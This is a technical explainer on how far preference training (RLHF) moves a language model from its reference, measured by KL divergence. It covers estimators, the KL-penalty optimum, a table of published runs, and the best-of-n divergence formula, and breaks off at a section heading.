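# How far preference training moves a language model from its starting point

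## What is measured when a trained model is compared with the model it started from?

A language model takes some text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it to the text, and repeating. Preference training, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shifts the probabilities so that responses people prefer become more likely. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how far they shift. Developers track it during training because a model that drifts too far from its starting point can write nonsense that still scores well.

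That starting point is itself a trained model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of documents. The resulting base model continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which is the same sort of training on example responses of the kind they want.

Preference training then requires a score for responses that nobody has written an example of. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure that later RLHF has largely kept. The researchers, working with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, showed human labelers four responses to the same prompt and asked which was best. They had tried asking for grades on an absolute scale, but people could not grade consistently. A second network, the reward model, learned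 from these choices to score any response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then sampled responses from the language model, scored them with the reward model, and raised the probability of those that scored well. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program that checks the answer replaces the reward model, and the divergence is defined the same way.

### From token probabilities to a single number

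The probability of a whole response is a product. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ a response of $T$ tokens, the last of them an end marker, then

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Now take two models, the trained model $\pi$ and the reference model $\rho$ from which we measure. For any one response we can ask how much likelier $\pi$ makes it than $\rho$ does, and take the logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over responses that the trained model itself writes:

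$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. One nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.7, in probability, or 1.44 bits. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two models give every response the same probability. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that a published figure normally also averages over a set of prompts. The figure therefore depends on those prompts as well as on the two models.

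The KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Averaging over the trained model's responses gives the reverse KL. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this imposes a large penalty when the new model puts substantial probability where the reference put little. The penalty is smaller when the new model stops producing some of the reference's responses. If it drops half of what the reference would have written and keeps the rest in proportion, the reverse KL is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Averaging over the reference's responses instead gives an infinite KL for the same change.

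Since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the log ratio for a response splits into one term per token. Average those terms over the trained model's responses, taking the next token first with the earlier ones held fixed, and each term becomes a KL divergence between two next-token distributions. This is the chain rule:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

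The per-sequence value is exactly the sum of the per-token values, provided we compute them along text the trained model wrote. Passages the trained model never writes contribute nothing, even if the two models would continue them very differently.

Suppose a model answers every request with "Yes" or "No" and then adds one more token. The reference model outputs "Yes" with probability 0.5, and after "Yes" it adds "gladly" with probability 0.2 and a full stop otherwise. Training raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.9 and the probability of "gladly" after "Yes" to 0.6, and doesn't change the probabilities of the tokens that follow "No".

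| Response | Reference | Trained | Log ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes gladly" | 0.10 | 0.54 | 1.69 |
| "Yes." | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
| "No", either ending | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.61 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the trained model's probabilities, is 0.71 nats, or 1.03 bits. Calculating token by token gives the same total. The choice between "Yes" and "No" contributes 0.37 nats. The divergence at the next token after "Yes" is 0.38 nats, but only nine in ten responses start with "Yes", so it adds 0.34. The total corresponds to an average factor of about two ($e^{0.71}$), but the change for a single response can be much larger, and "Yes gladly" became more than five times as likely.

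### Estimating it from samples

Nobody can fill in such a table for a real model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are more than $10^{112}$ possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length Ziegler and colleagues used in some of their experiments. In practice, researchers estimate the divergence by sampling. They have the trained model write a response, compute the log-probability that each model gives to every token, and subtract the starting model's total from the trained model's. The difference is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, meaning that it is right on average. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which documents a variant of this estimate, the result is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution in the first slot of the divergence, which here is the trained model. With text from any other source, the result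 estimates neither direction of KL.

An estimate from a single response can be far off even if such estimates are correct on average. In the toy case, the true value is 0.71 nats, but a single response gives 1.69, −0.11 or −1.61. The estimate is negative 46% of the time, although the true divergence can't be negative, and its standard deviation is 1.14 nats, larger than the divergence itself. Small divergences are especially hard to measure. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) found that for pairs of bell curves, the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate was twice the true divergence when that divergence was 0.5 nats, and twenty times when it was 0.005 nats.

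Language models have a milder form of this problem. Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 already tuned on film reviews, trained it further to write positive ones, and measured 6.76 nats between the two versions. With one sample for each of 512 prompts, their estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16. If that describes the average over all the prompts, the standard deviation for a single response is about 3.6 nats (0.16 times the square root of 512). An average over a few hundred responses would then typically be off by only a fraction of a nat, but an average over a handful would be unreliable.

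There are two common ways to reduce the noise in the estimate. Schulman's adds a correction that averages zero. If $r$ is the reference's probability divided by the trained model's, the estimate becomes $(r-1)-\log r$, which is never negative. This is usually called k3, and the plain log ratio k1. In his tests on bell curves, k3 was much less noisy than k1 when the true divergence was 0.005 nats and somewhat less noisy when it was 0.5. But when Amini and colleagues applied k3 to whole responses, it did far worse than k1, giving 6.28 ± 2.54 where the right answer was 6.76, because $r$ can be enormous for the occasional response that was likely under the reference but is very unlikely under the trained model. Training code generally applies k3 one token at a time, which makes this problem milder. Amini and colleagues instead use the chain rule, computing the exact divergence between the two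 models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response and adding these up. This reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 while requiring the same order of computation. In the toy case it reduces the standard deviation from 1.14 to 0.11, because most of the noise there comes from which token the model happened to draw.

### What the penalty asks for

The divergence is more than a diagnostic. In the classic recipe it is part of what the training optimizes. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted from each response's score the log ratio times a coefficient $\beta$, so that on average training maximizes

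$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho),$$

with $r(x,y)$ now standing for the reward. The coefficient is a price, in units of reward per nat. They wanted the penalty for several reasons. It keeps some variety in the responses, and it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model had learned to judge. In their style tasks it also did part of the job that the reward did not: labelers rated style, and the penalty was there to keep the text coherent and on topic.

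This objective has an exact solution. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why this is the best possible, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^{*}/\rho)+\beta\log Z$, and put that into the objective. The terms in $\rho$ cancel and what remains is

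$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is a divergence, so it reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^{*}$. The result is old in statistics, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a recent proof along these lines. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives an interpretation that is still used, in which the reference model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the optimum is the belief after updating. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls this optimum the "reward-tilted reference".

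In the toy case, the trained model is exactly what the formula gives at $\beta=0.1$ if the reward model scores "Yes gladly" 0.18 above "Yes." and 0.33 above "No". Modest differences in score are enough because the formula divides them by $\beta$ and exponentiates the result. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards so that the reference model's responses had a standard deviation of 1, and they used $\beta=0.1$ for summarizing news articles. At the optimum, if one summary scored one standard deviation above another, training would have multiplied the ratio of its probability to the other's by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

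The formula for the optimum multiplies each response's probability under the reference by a factor, so a response that is impossible under the reference stays impossible. In practice a language model gives every token some probability, however small, so the formula excludes nothing. Zeros do appear when a sampler discards unlikely tokens before drawing, as many do. The KL divergence may then be undefined, which is one reason *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared models with a bounded divergence related to KL.

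Ziegler and colleagues could check how closely a real run follows the formula in an experiment where the reward was a known sentiment classifier. They drew many continuations from the reference model and reweighted them. After two million training continuations, their model was well short of the best reward available at its divergence, and longer training closed most of the gap. Training changes the divergence by changing both the log ratio of each response and which responses the model writes. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show that putting the KL estimate directly into the loss, as many recent trainers do, gives a gradient that includes only the first effect. For k1 that part averages to zero, so on average the penalty does not pull the model toward the reference. For k3 there is a pull, but it is not the gradient of the KL divergence. When they trained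 models on mathematics problems, k1 in the loss was unstable, while k3 in the loss was biased but stable. Subtracting k1 from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues had done, was stable and gave the correct gradient. The same nominal $\beta$ can therefore correspond to different penalties in two papers.

Many recent recipes have no divergence penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among those that dropped it. Without the penalty, the formula for the optimum no longer applies, but the divergence is still well defined and researchers can still log it.

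### Two ways to misread a reported figure

A KL value measures distance from a reference model, which Lambert notes is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source library, copies the model the run starts from unless the user supplies another reference. The KL value then leaves out any changes made between the base model and that starting point. Even Ziegler and colleagues, who worked before the modern pipeline existed, measured from a version of GPT-2 whose probabilities they had sharpened by sampling at a lower temperature. For the style tasks, they had also fine-tuned it on a collection of books.

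The term "base model" can also mislead, because it sometimes refers to a model that has already been tuned. Shah and colleagues use it for their reference throughout, though two of the three models they trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had already been through instruction tuning. Lambert shows a run that does start from a base model, the open model OLMo-2-7B, with no supervised fine-tuning beforehand, so the logged KL measures the full distance from the base model.

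Nor can one recover the missing part by measuring the fine-tuning step separately and adding it on. KL divergences do not add up along a path. Writing $\rho$ for the fine-tuned model and $b$ for the base model, the correct identity is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,b)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\rho(y\mid x)}{b(y\mid x)}\right],$$

and the last term is an average over the final model's responses, where the divergence of the fine-tuning step would average over the fine-tuned model's. The difference can be large. Suppose the toy reference had itself come from a base model that gave "Yes gladly" a probability of 0.01, "Yes." 0.19 and "No" 0.80, with the same endings after "No". Fine-tuning moved that model by 0.29 nats and preference training by 0.71, which seems to make 1.00. The actual divergence of the final model from the base is 2.18 nats, because preference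 training pushed further in a direction that fine-tuning had already begun. To get this number someone has to run the base model over the final model's responses.

Readers may also mistake a per-token mean for a per-sequence sum, because training logs often label the value just "kl". In Hugging Face's PPO code, the penalty uses the sum over the response. With GRPO, an algorithm common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the loss in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* divides by the number of tokens, and GRPO code in circulation also logs the KL as a per-token average. This trainer sets $\beta$ to zero by default, in which case it logs no KL. A logged per-token mean of 0.02 looks negligible, but it adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token answer and 100 nats over a 5,000-token chain of reasoning. PPO logs also include `policy/approxkl_avg`, which compares the model with a slightly earlier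 version of itself and does not measure its distance from the reference.

If a log averages the per-token figures within each response before averaging across responses, multiplying the result by the average response length only roughly approximates the per-sequence mean. Suppose one response has 100 tokens at 0.1 nats per token and another has 900 tokens at 0.01. Their totals are 10 and 9 nats, so the per-sequence mean is 9.5. But the mean of the two per-token figures is 0.055 and the mean length is 500, which gives a product of 27.5, nearly three times the correct value.

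## How many nats have published preference-training runs reported?

The exact values in the table below lie between about 2 and 19 nats per response, excluding experiments designed to increase the divergence. Nearly all come from three OpenAI projects between 2019 and 2021, on models with 760 million to 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Anthropic gave only a rough upper limit of 100 nats for its 2022 assistants.

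### From GPT-2 to the first assistants

Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence in advance for each of their two style tasks. GPT-2 continued book excerpts by 24 tokens, and labelers rewarded either vivid physical description, with a target of 6 nats, or a positive, happy mood, with a target of 10. During training, a control rule adjusted β by up to 2% at a time to move the divergence toward the target. Three labelers then compared continuations from the trained and starting models on 1,024 excerpts, and the majority preferred the trained model 86% of the time for description and 88% for mood. In one example, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. The starting model continued with one of them introducing herself, while the model trained for mood continued with the constable smiling and waving them in.

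In their summarization runs, the researchers held β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts, but didn't report the resulting divergence. That figure would have been useful because these models started from GPT-2 without supervised fine-tuning and changed a great deal. They ended up copying whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give the fullest account, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries, then trained them further with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm of early RLHF. An appendix lists six of these models, each with its β and its KL divergence from the supervised model. The run with the highest β, 0.35, ended at 1.8 nats. Three runs against a later reward model, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and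 0.05, ended at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The two final models both had β at 0.05 and ended at 18.0 nats (1.3 billion parameters) and 14.0 nats (6.7 billion). The project also used best-of-n selection, which never exceeded 5.2 nats.

Labelers preferred the final 1.3B model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times as large 43% of the time. The 6.7B model reached about 65% after a correction for length that lowered its score by about 5 points. These percentages and the KL divergences describe somewhat different behaviour. For the final comparisons, the researchers had every model output its most likely token at each step, whereas the KL divergence describes responses drawn at random from the model's probabilities.

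In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to answer questions by searching the web through a text-based browser. They first used supervised training to teach the models to imitate people using the browser, then ran PPO with β at 0.02. They decided when to stop based on the reward model's score for a given number of nats, and for the largest model they also compared a couple of divergence budgets by human evaluation. They stopped at 10.5 nats for the 760M model, 6.8 for the 13B model and about 12 for the 175B model. Labelers only slightly preferred the results to the supervised models' answers, and the researchers instead used best-of-n on the supervised models for their main evaluations.

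The last of these early runs produced general assistants. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They set β to 0.001 and say that the divergence was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty probably mattered little and may have been unnecessary. At 100 nats, the penalty is only 0.1 points of reward. On their scale, a lead of 0.1 points raises the predicted chance that people prefer a response from 50% to 52.5%. Crowdworkers preferred the best of these assistants to professional writers about 57% of the time, though the team advises treating this result with caution.

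The table collects these runs and the sentiment-tuned GPT-2 that Amini and colleagues measured. Every per-token figure is derived by dividing the divergence per response by the response length. Where only the maximum length is known, the divisor is that maximum, so the figure is a lower bound.

| Run | Model size | Reference model | Response length (tokens) | β | KL per response (nats) | KL per token (derived) | Human preference |
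|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, descriptive text | 774M | GPT-2 tuned on books, temperature 0.7 | 24 | varied | 6 (target) | 0.25 | 86% over starting model |
| Same, positive text | 774M | same | 24 | varied | 10 (target) | 0.42 | 88% over starting model |
| Same, news summaries | 774M | GPT-2, temperature 0.5 | up to 75 | 0.1 | not given | — | 91% over starting model |
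| Same, Reddit summaries | 774M | GPT-2, temperature 0.7 | up to 75 | 0.03 | not given | — | 96% over starting model |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020, early run | 1.3B | earlier supervised model | under 48 | 0.35 | 1.8 | at least 0.04 | — |
| Same, second reward model | 1.3B | final supervised model | under 48 | 0.10 | 3.8 | at least 0.08 | — |
| Same | 1.3B | same | under 48 | 0.07 | 9.4 | at least 0.20 | — |
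| Same | 1.3B | same | under 48 | 0.05 | 19.0 | at least 0.40 | — |
| Same, final small model | 1.3B | same | under 48 | 0.05 | 18.0 | at least 0.38 | 61% over human summaries |
| Same, final large model | 6.7B | 6.7B supervised model | under 48 | 0.05 | 14.0 | at least 0.29 | about 70% over human summaries (derived) |
| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | 760M; 13B; 175B | supervised model of the same size | a whole episode | 0.02 | 10.5; 6.8; about 12 | — | slight gain over supervised models |
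| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | up to 52B | model before reinforcement learning | — | 0.001 | typically below 100 | — | 57% over professional writers |
| Amini and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-2 | GPT-2 tuned on film reviews | — | — | 6.76 | — | — |

Researchers arrived at the numbers in the sixth column in different ways. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a target value, Stiennon and colleagues set the strength of the KL penalty and recorded where training ended up, and Nakano and colleagues chose a stopping point. So when two rows have similar values, such as 10 and 10.5 nats, the similarity partly reflects how much divergence researchers thought was sensible.

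Readers also can't infer a missing divergence from β. The summarization models with a β of 0.05 finished between 14 and 19 nats, and the WebGPT models had lower divergences despite a lower β. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03 for Reddit summaries, but that isn't enough to tell whether those models moved by 10 nats or 50.

### Short and long responses

Longer responses have more room to accumulate divergence. The final 1.3B summarizer moved 18 nats in total, compared with 10 for the model trained for a positive mood. Per token, they moved about the same distance, at least 0.38 nats for the summarizer and 0.42 for the mood model. The summarizer's per-token figure is unlikely to be far above 0.38, because Stiennon and colleagues observed that their trained models tended to write close to the length limit. If the average summary had 40 tokens, the figure would be 0.45.

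The same change can look very large or modest depending on whether it is measured per summary or per token. A divergence of 18 nats per summary means that the trained model gave its own summaries, on a geometric average, about 66 million times the probability that the supervised model gave them. At 0.38 nats per token, the same average is about 1.5 times the probability for each token. Either figure works for comparing runs on similar tasks, but the per-token figure is fairer when the lengths differ and the training affects the whole response. If training mainly changes the opening words, the divergence per response may hardly grow with length, so dividing by length makes the change in long responses look smaller than it is.

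The WebGPT totals can't be converted to nats per token, even roughly, because the researchers gave no average token count for the stopping points. An episode is a chain of actions, such as sending a search query, following a link or quoting a passage, and then the answer, and the researchers summed the divergence over all of it. They also inserted extra episodes in which the model only wrote an answer from references already collected, with 16 answering phases for each browsing phase. If an episode ran to 500 tokens, 12 nats would be 0.024 per token, about a sixteenth of the summarizer's figure. On that assumption, the 175B model would have moved much less per token than any of the final summarizers, although its total is close to theirs.

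Response length also affects how to interpret the ceiling from Bai and colleagues, because a dialogue assistant writes longer responses than a summarizer. If the assistant moved by 0.4 nats per token, as the early models did, it would reach 100 nats at 250 tokens. A value "typically below 100" is therefore compatible with a per-token change as large as the summarizers' or many times smaller.

### What the reference leaves out

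The distances in the table are not all measured from the same starting model. Among the six models of Stiennon and colleagues, only four share a reference model. The 1.8-nat run started from an earlier supervised model, and the large final model started from a supervised model of its own size. The 18.0 and 14.0 values are therefore measured from different models, and the two runs also used different reward models, so the values don't show that the larger model needed a smaller change.

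Sampling temperature also changes the starting point. Ziegler and colleagues measured their style models from a GPT-2 sharpened to a temperature of 0.7, so the 6 and 10 nats exclude the distance between that model and the unsharpened one, which may not be small. For example, if a next-token distribution gives one token a probability of 0.5 and ten others 0.05 each, a temperature of 0.7 raises the first to 0.73 and lowers the others to 0.027. The sharpened distribution is then 0.11 nats from the original. If all 24 positions had this distribution, the temperature alone would account for 2.6 nats.

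The starting models had also learned different amounts of the task before measurement began. Stiennon and colleagues' reference model had been trained on the human summaries of a large filtered collection of Reddit posts. It already wrote short summaries in the right form, so the nats measured during reinforcement learning came from improving them. Among the runs with a reported figure, Bai and colleagues' assistants are at the other extreme. They had no supervised training on human demonstrations, only context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one, and which Bai and colleagues liken to simple prompting. Their ceiling therefore covers more of the distance from the base model than the WebGPT figures do, which may explain part of the gap between 100 nats and 12.

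Preference training also appears to help less, for the same number of nats, when the reference model is better. Nakano and colleagues found that carefully tuning the supervised model, especially its training time and sampling temperature, closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the model trained with reinforcement learning.

Studies also differ in how they estimate the divergence. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) replaces the noisy plain average of log ratios with an average of half the square of the log ratio. This is close to the KL divergence when the two models are nearly identical, but not when whole responses have moved by many nats. If every response had a log ratio of exactly 10 nats, the divergence would be 10 and the estimate 50. The estimate is too high on average whenever the true value exceeds 2 nats, because half the square of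 a number above 2 is larger than the number itself. The distortion should be much smaller if the code applies the formula to one token at a time and adds up the results. Readers need to know which formula produced each "KL" curve before comparing the curves' heights.

The win rates in the last column are the least comparable figures in the table, so plotting them against the nats would not show how much each nat improves a model. Ziegler and colleagues mostly compared a trained model with its own starting point, Stiennon and colleagues with summaries by people, and Bai and colleagues with professional writers. The labelers also differed. In the 2019 work, the Reddit summarizer beat human-written summaries 96% of the time, compared with 61% for a larger model a year later, though the later model was not worse. The 2019 labelers had favoured copied sentences, perhaps because copying is quick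 to check, and the researchers themselves thought the summaries fairly poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely, until the labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time on a test set, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

### The unmeasured step from the base model

For all the rows with a supervised reference, the distance from the base model would be the most useful figure to add, but it is also the hardest to find. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) comes close, reporting the KL divergence between the pretrained model LLaMA-3-8B and versions of it fine-tuned on several datasets. However, it measures the divergence only at the first token of the answer, which gives just one term of the chain-rule sum for the whole response.

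They also restricted the comparison to the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model ranked highest and rescaled both models' probabilities over those ten, to keep irrelevant words from distorting the result. This is reasonable for tracing how fine-tuning affects factual knowledge, but as a measure of distance it can miss the main effect. Suppose the fine-tuned model always begins its answer with one of ten tokens, and the base model gives those ten a joint probability of 1% because it would usually continue the text in some other way. The divergence at that token is then at least 4.6 nats ($\log 100$). If the base model divides that 1% among them in the same proportions as the fine-tuned model, rescaling reduces the divergence to zero. The measure then misses the change from continuing text to answering a question, which is a large part of what supervised fine-tuning does to a base model.

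Training logs offer another way in. Lambert shows that the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning equals the KL divergence from the distribution of the demonstrations to the model, plus a constant that depends only on the data. Subtract the fine-tuned model's loss from the base model's loss on the same held-out demonstrations and the constant cancels. Writing $D$ for the distribution of the demonstrations, $b$ for the base model and $\rho$ for the fine-tuned one, this gives

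$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\left[\log\frac{\rho(y\mid x)}{b(y\mid x)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,b)-\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,\rho).$$

The left side is the fall in loss, summed over a response. If the fine-tuned model matched the demonstrations perfectly, the last term would be zero and the fall in loss would equal the divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base model. A fall of 0.5 nats per token on 40-token summaries would then mean a divergence of 20 nats, as much as the largest value in the table. Real models do not match their data perfectly, so the fall in loss only estimates the divergence, with an error of unknown size. The estimate is especially poor for models that overfit, because a model can keep moving away from the base model while its held-out loss gets worse. Nakano and colleagues deliberately trained their supervised models past the point of lowest validation loss because the reward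 model's score kept improving.

One experiment gives a sense of scale for supervised fine-tuning in general, though not for the first step after pretraining. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and a Mistral model for safety with reinforcement learning, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They varied the learning rate by a factor of 60, trained for one or two passes through the data, and tried both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters. Most of the resulting models stayed within 0.3 nats per token of the model before fine-tuning, which would be 60 nats on a 200-token answer.

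So an ordinary supervised run on one narrow dataset can move a model about as far per token as all of preference training moved the early summarizers. The first supervised stage, which has to get a base model to answer at all, probably moves it at least as far. If so, the values in the table cover the smaller part of the distance from the base model, but nobody can confirm this from these figures. The toy example in the previous section showed that even exact values for the two steps would not add up to the total.

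The 2019 summarization models would have provided the most direct evidence because they went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Apart from the effect of temperature, their divergence would have been the full distance from a base model, but it is one of the values the researchers did not report.

### What recent runs report

Preference-training experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure divergence, but usually in a form that does not fit the table. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) repeated the two classic tasks, Reddit summaries and assistant dialogue, with Pythia-1B, a small open model. They compared PPO with a new algorithm over a range of penalty coefficients and plotted each model's final reward against its KL divergence from the supervised model. The two algorithms reached similar rewards at the same divergence, and the points were scattered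 enough that a larger divergence did not always come with a higher reward. The runs were short, using 75,000 sampled responses where Stiennon and colleagues used a million. A language model, GPT-4o mini, judged the outputs on 32 prompts per dataset, so there is no human preference result to compare with the divergences.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also reports its divergences as curves. It compares the usual KL penalty with a method that has no reference model, using Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With the KL penalty, the 6.9B model trained stably and diverged only slightly, and the paper concludes that the useful amount of divergence varies with model size. This is another reason not to assume that a value from a small open model applies to a large one.

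*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (November 2026) gives exact figures for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Averaged over eight repetitions of the run, the mean divergence from the reference model was 0.022, 0.057, 0.083 and 0.082 nats per token at four successive checkpoints. The eight final values ranged from 0.071 to 0.093, so repetition alone changed the result by about a tenth in either direction.

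The per-token figure for this run is about a quarter of the figure for the summarizers of 2020, but the two measure different things. The DPO researchers computed theirs on the correct answers in their dataset for one task, extracting information from text, whereas the chain rule requires responses written by the trained model. If DPO made the model write in a new way that the correct answers don't contain, this measurement would miss it. The researchers also warn that drift on other tasks may be larger. Between the last two checkpoints, the divergence did not change, but the margin by which the model favoured the better response over the worse one grew from about 5 to about 7, which hints at drift that the measurement missed.

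Other recent work measures divergence on the right text but answers a narrower question. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used a model's internal signals as a reward for factual accuracy, then compared the trained model with its predecessor token by token. It computed the divergence of the trained model from the old one on the trained model's responses, and the reverse on the old model's responses, averaging separately over tokens in supported and unsupported factual claims. These averages are more useful than one number per response for finding out whether training acted on the false claims in particular. They don't fit in the table, though, because they cover only selected tokens and were taken within each response before being averaged across responses. *Sparse but Critical*, on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, doesn't fit either, because it reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence,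 which cannot exceed 0.69 nats at a token, and the table lists KL divergences.

The latest rows for large laboratories' own assistants are from 2022. The table does not include InstructGPT, Sparrow, Llama 2, Tülu or OLMo, and any of them may have a published value. But the practice that produced the early figures has become less common. Ziegler and colleagues used the divergence to guide training, and Nakano and colleagues used it to decide when to stop. A team that trains without a penalty doesn't need the divergence, so it has a figure to publish only if it measures the divergence separately.

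Outsiders could measure this distance for open models. Two projects have rebuilt the early experiments in public. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) set out to match the learning curves of the 2019 style tasks, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) did the same for the Reddit summaries. Anyone with the weights of a base model, its supervised version and its final version can sample responses from the final version and score them with all three. That would give the final version's distance from both earlier models on the same text, and the average response length needed to compare the result with other runs.

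## How many nats does picking the best of n samples cost?

Best-of-n selection improves a model's responses without any training. The method samples n responses from the reference model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A user who sees only the selected responses is in effect using a different model, one that gives more probability to high-scoring responses. This model's KL divergence from the reference is unusually easy to estimate, because a short formula in n approximates it well. Researchers therefore often use best-of-n as a yardstick for training runs.

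### Deriving the formula

We can rank all the responses that the reference model might give to a prompt by their scores. A response's rank $u$ is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than it does, so a response with $u=0.99$ is at the edge of the top 1%. We assume for now that no two responses have the same score and that each has a negligible probability. The rank of a response drawn from the reference model is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout that range.

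The winner of n draws ranks at or below $u$ only if every draw does. The draws are independent, so the probability of this is $u^n$, and the winner's density is the derivative, $n\,u^{n-1}$. Selection depends on nothing but rank, so it makes a response at rank $u$ exactly $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average log of that factor over the winners:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\big[\log n+(n-1)\log u\big]\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

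The second equality holds because the average of $\log u$ over the winners is $-1/n$. The term $\log n$ is the log ratio for the best possible response, which becomes n times as likely, the largest increase any response can get. The subtracted term approaches 1 as n grows and accounts for winners usually ranking a little below the top.

Stiennon and colleagues used this formula for ten best-of-n policies whose summaries they sent to labelers for comparison. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used it throughout *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), first with up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then, to test a prediction, with up to 60,000. The table also gives the chance that the winner outscores one fresh sample from the reference. This chance is $n/(n+1)$ because each of the $n+1$ samples is equally likely to be the best.

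| n | KL (nats) | Win rate over one sample, by the reward model's scores | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | — |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | — |
| 8 | 1.2 | 88.9% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| 128 | 3.9 | 99.2% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| 512 | 5.2 | 99.8% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% | Gao and colleagues |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | Gao and colleagues |

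In a separate test, Stiennon and colleagues went up to 2,048 samples, or 6.6 nats, so the earlier maximum of 5.2 nats applies only to the ten policies. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution, and the formula leaves out the divergence this adds. At 0.11 nats per token, as in the previous section's example, the sharpening would add 4.4 nats over a 40-token summary, more than picking the best of 128 adds.

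Doubling n adds slightly less than 0.69 nats, so the divergence stays small even when n is very large. But the distribution of responses already changes a great deal at n = 64, where the divergence is 3.2 nats. Only the top 6.4% of responses become more likely, and the rest become less likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) also gives the divergence in the opposite order, averaged over the reference's responses. This is $n-1-\log n$, or 59 nats for n = 64, because best-of-64 almost never returns most of what the reference would write.

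### Why the formula is only an upper bound

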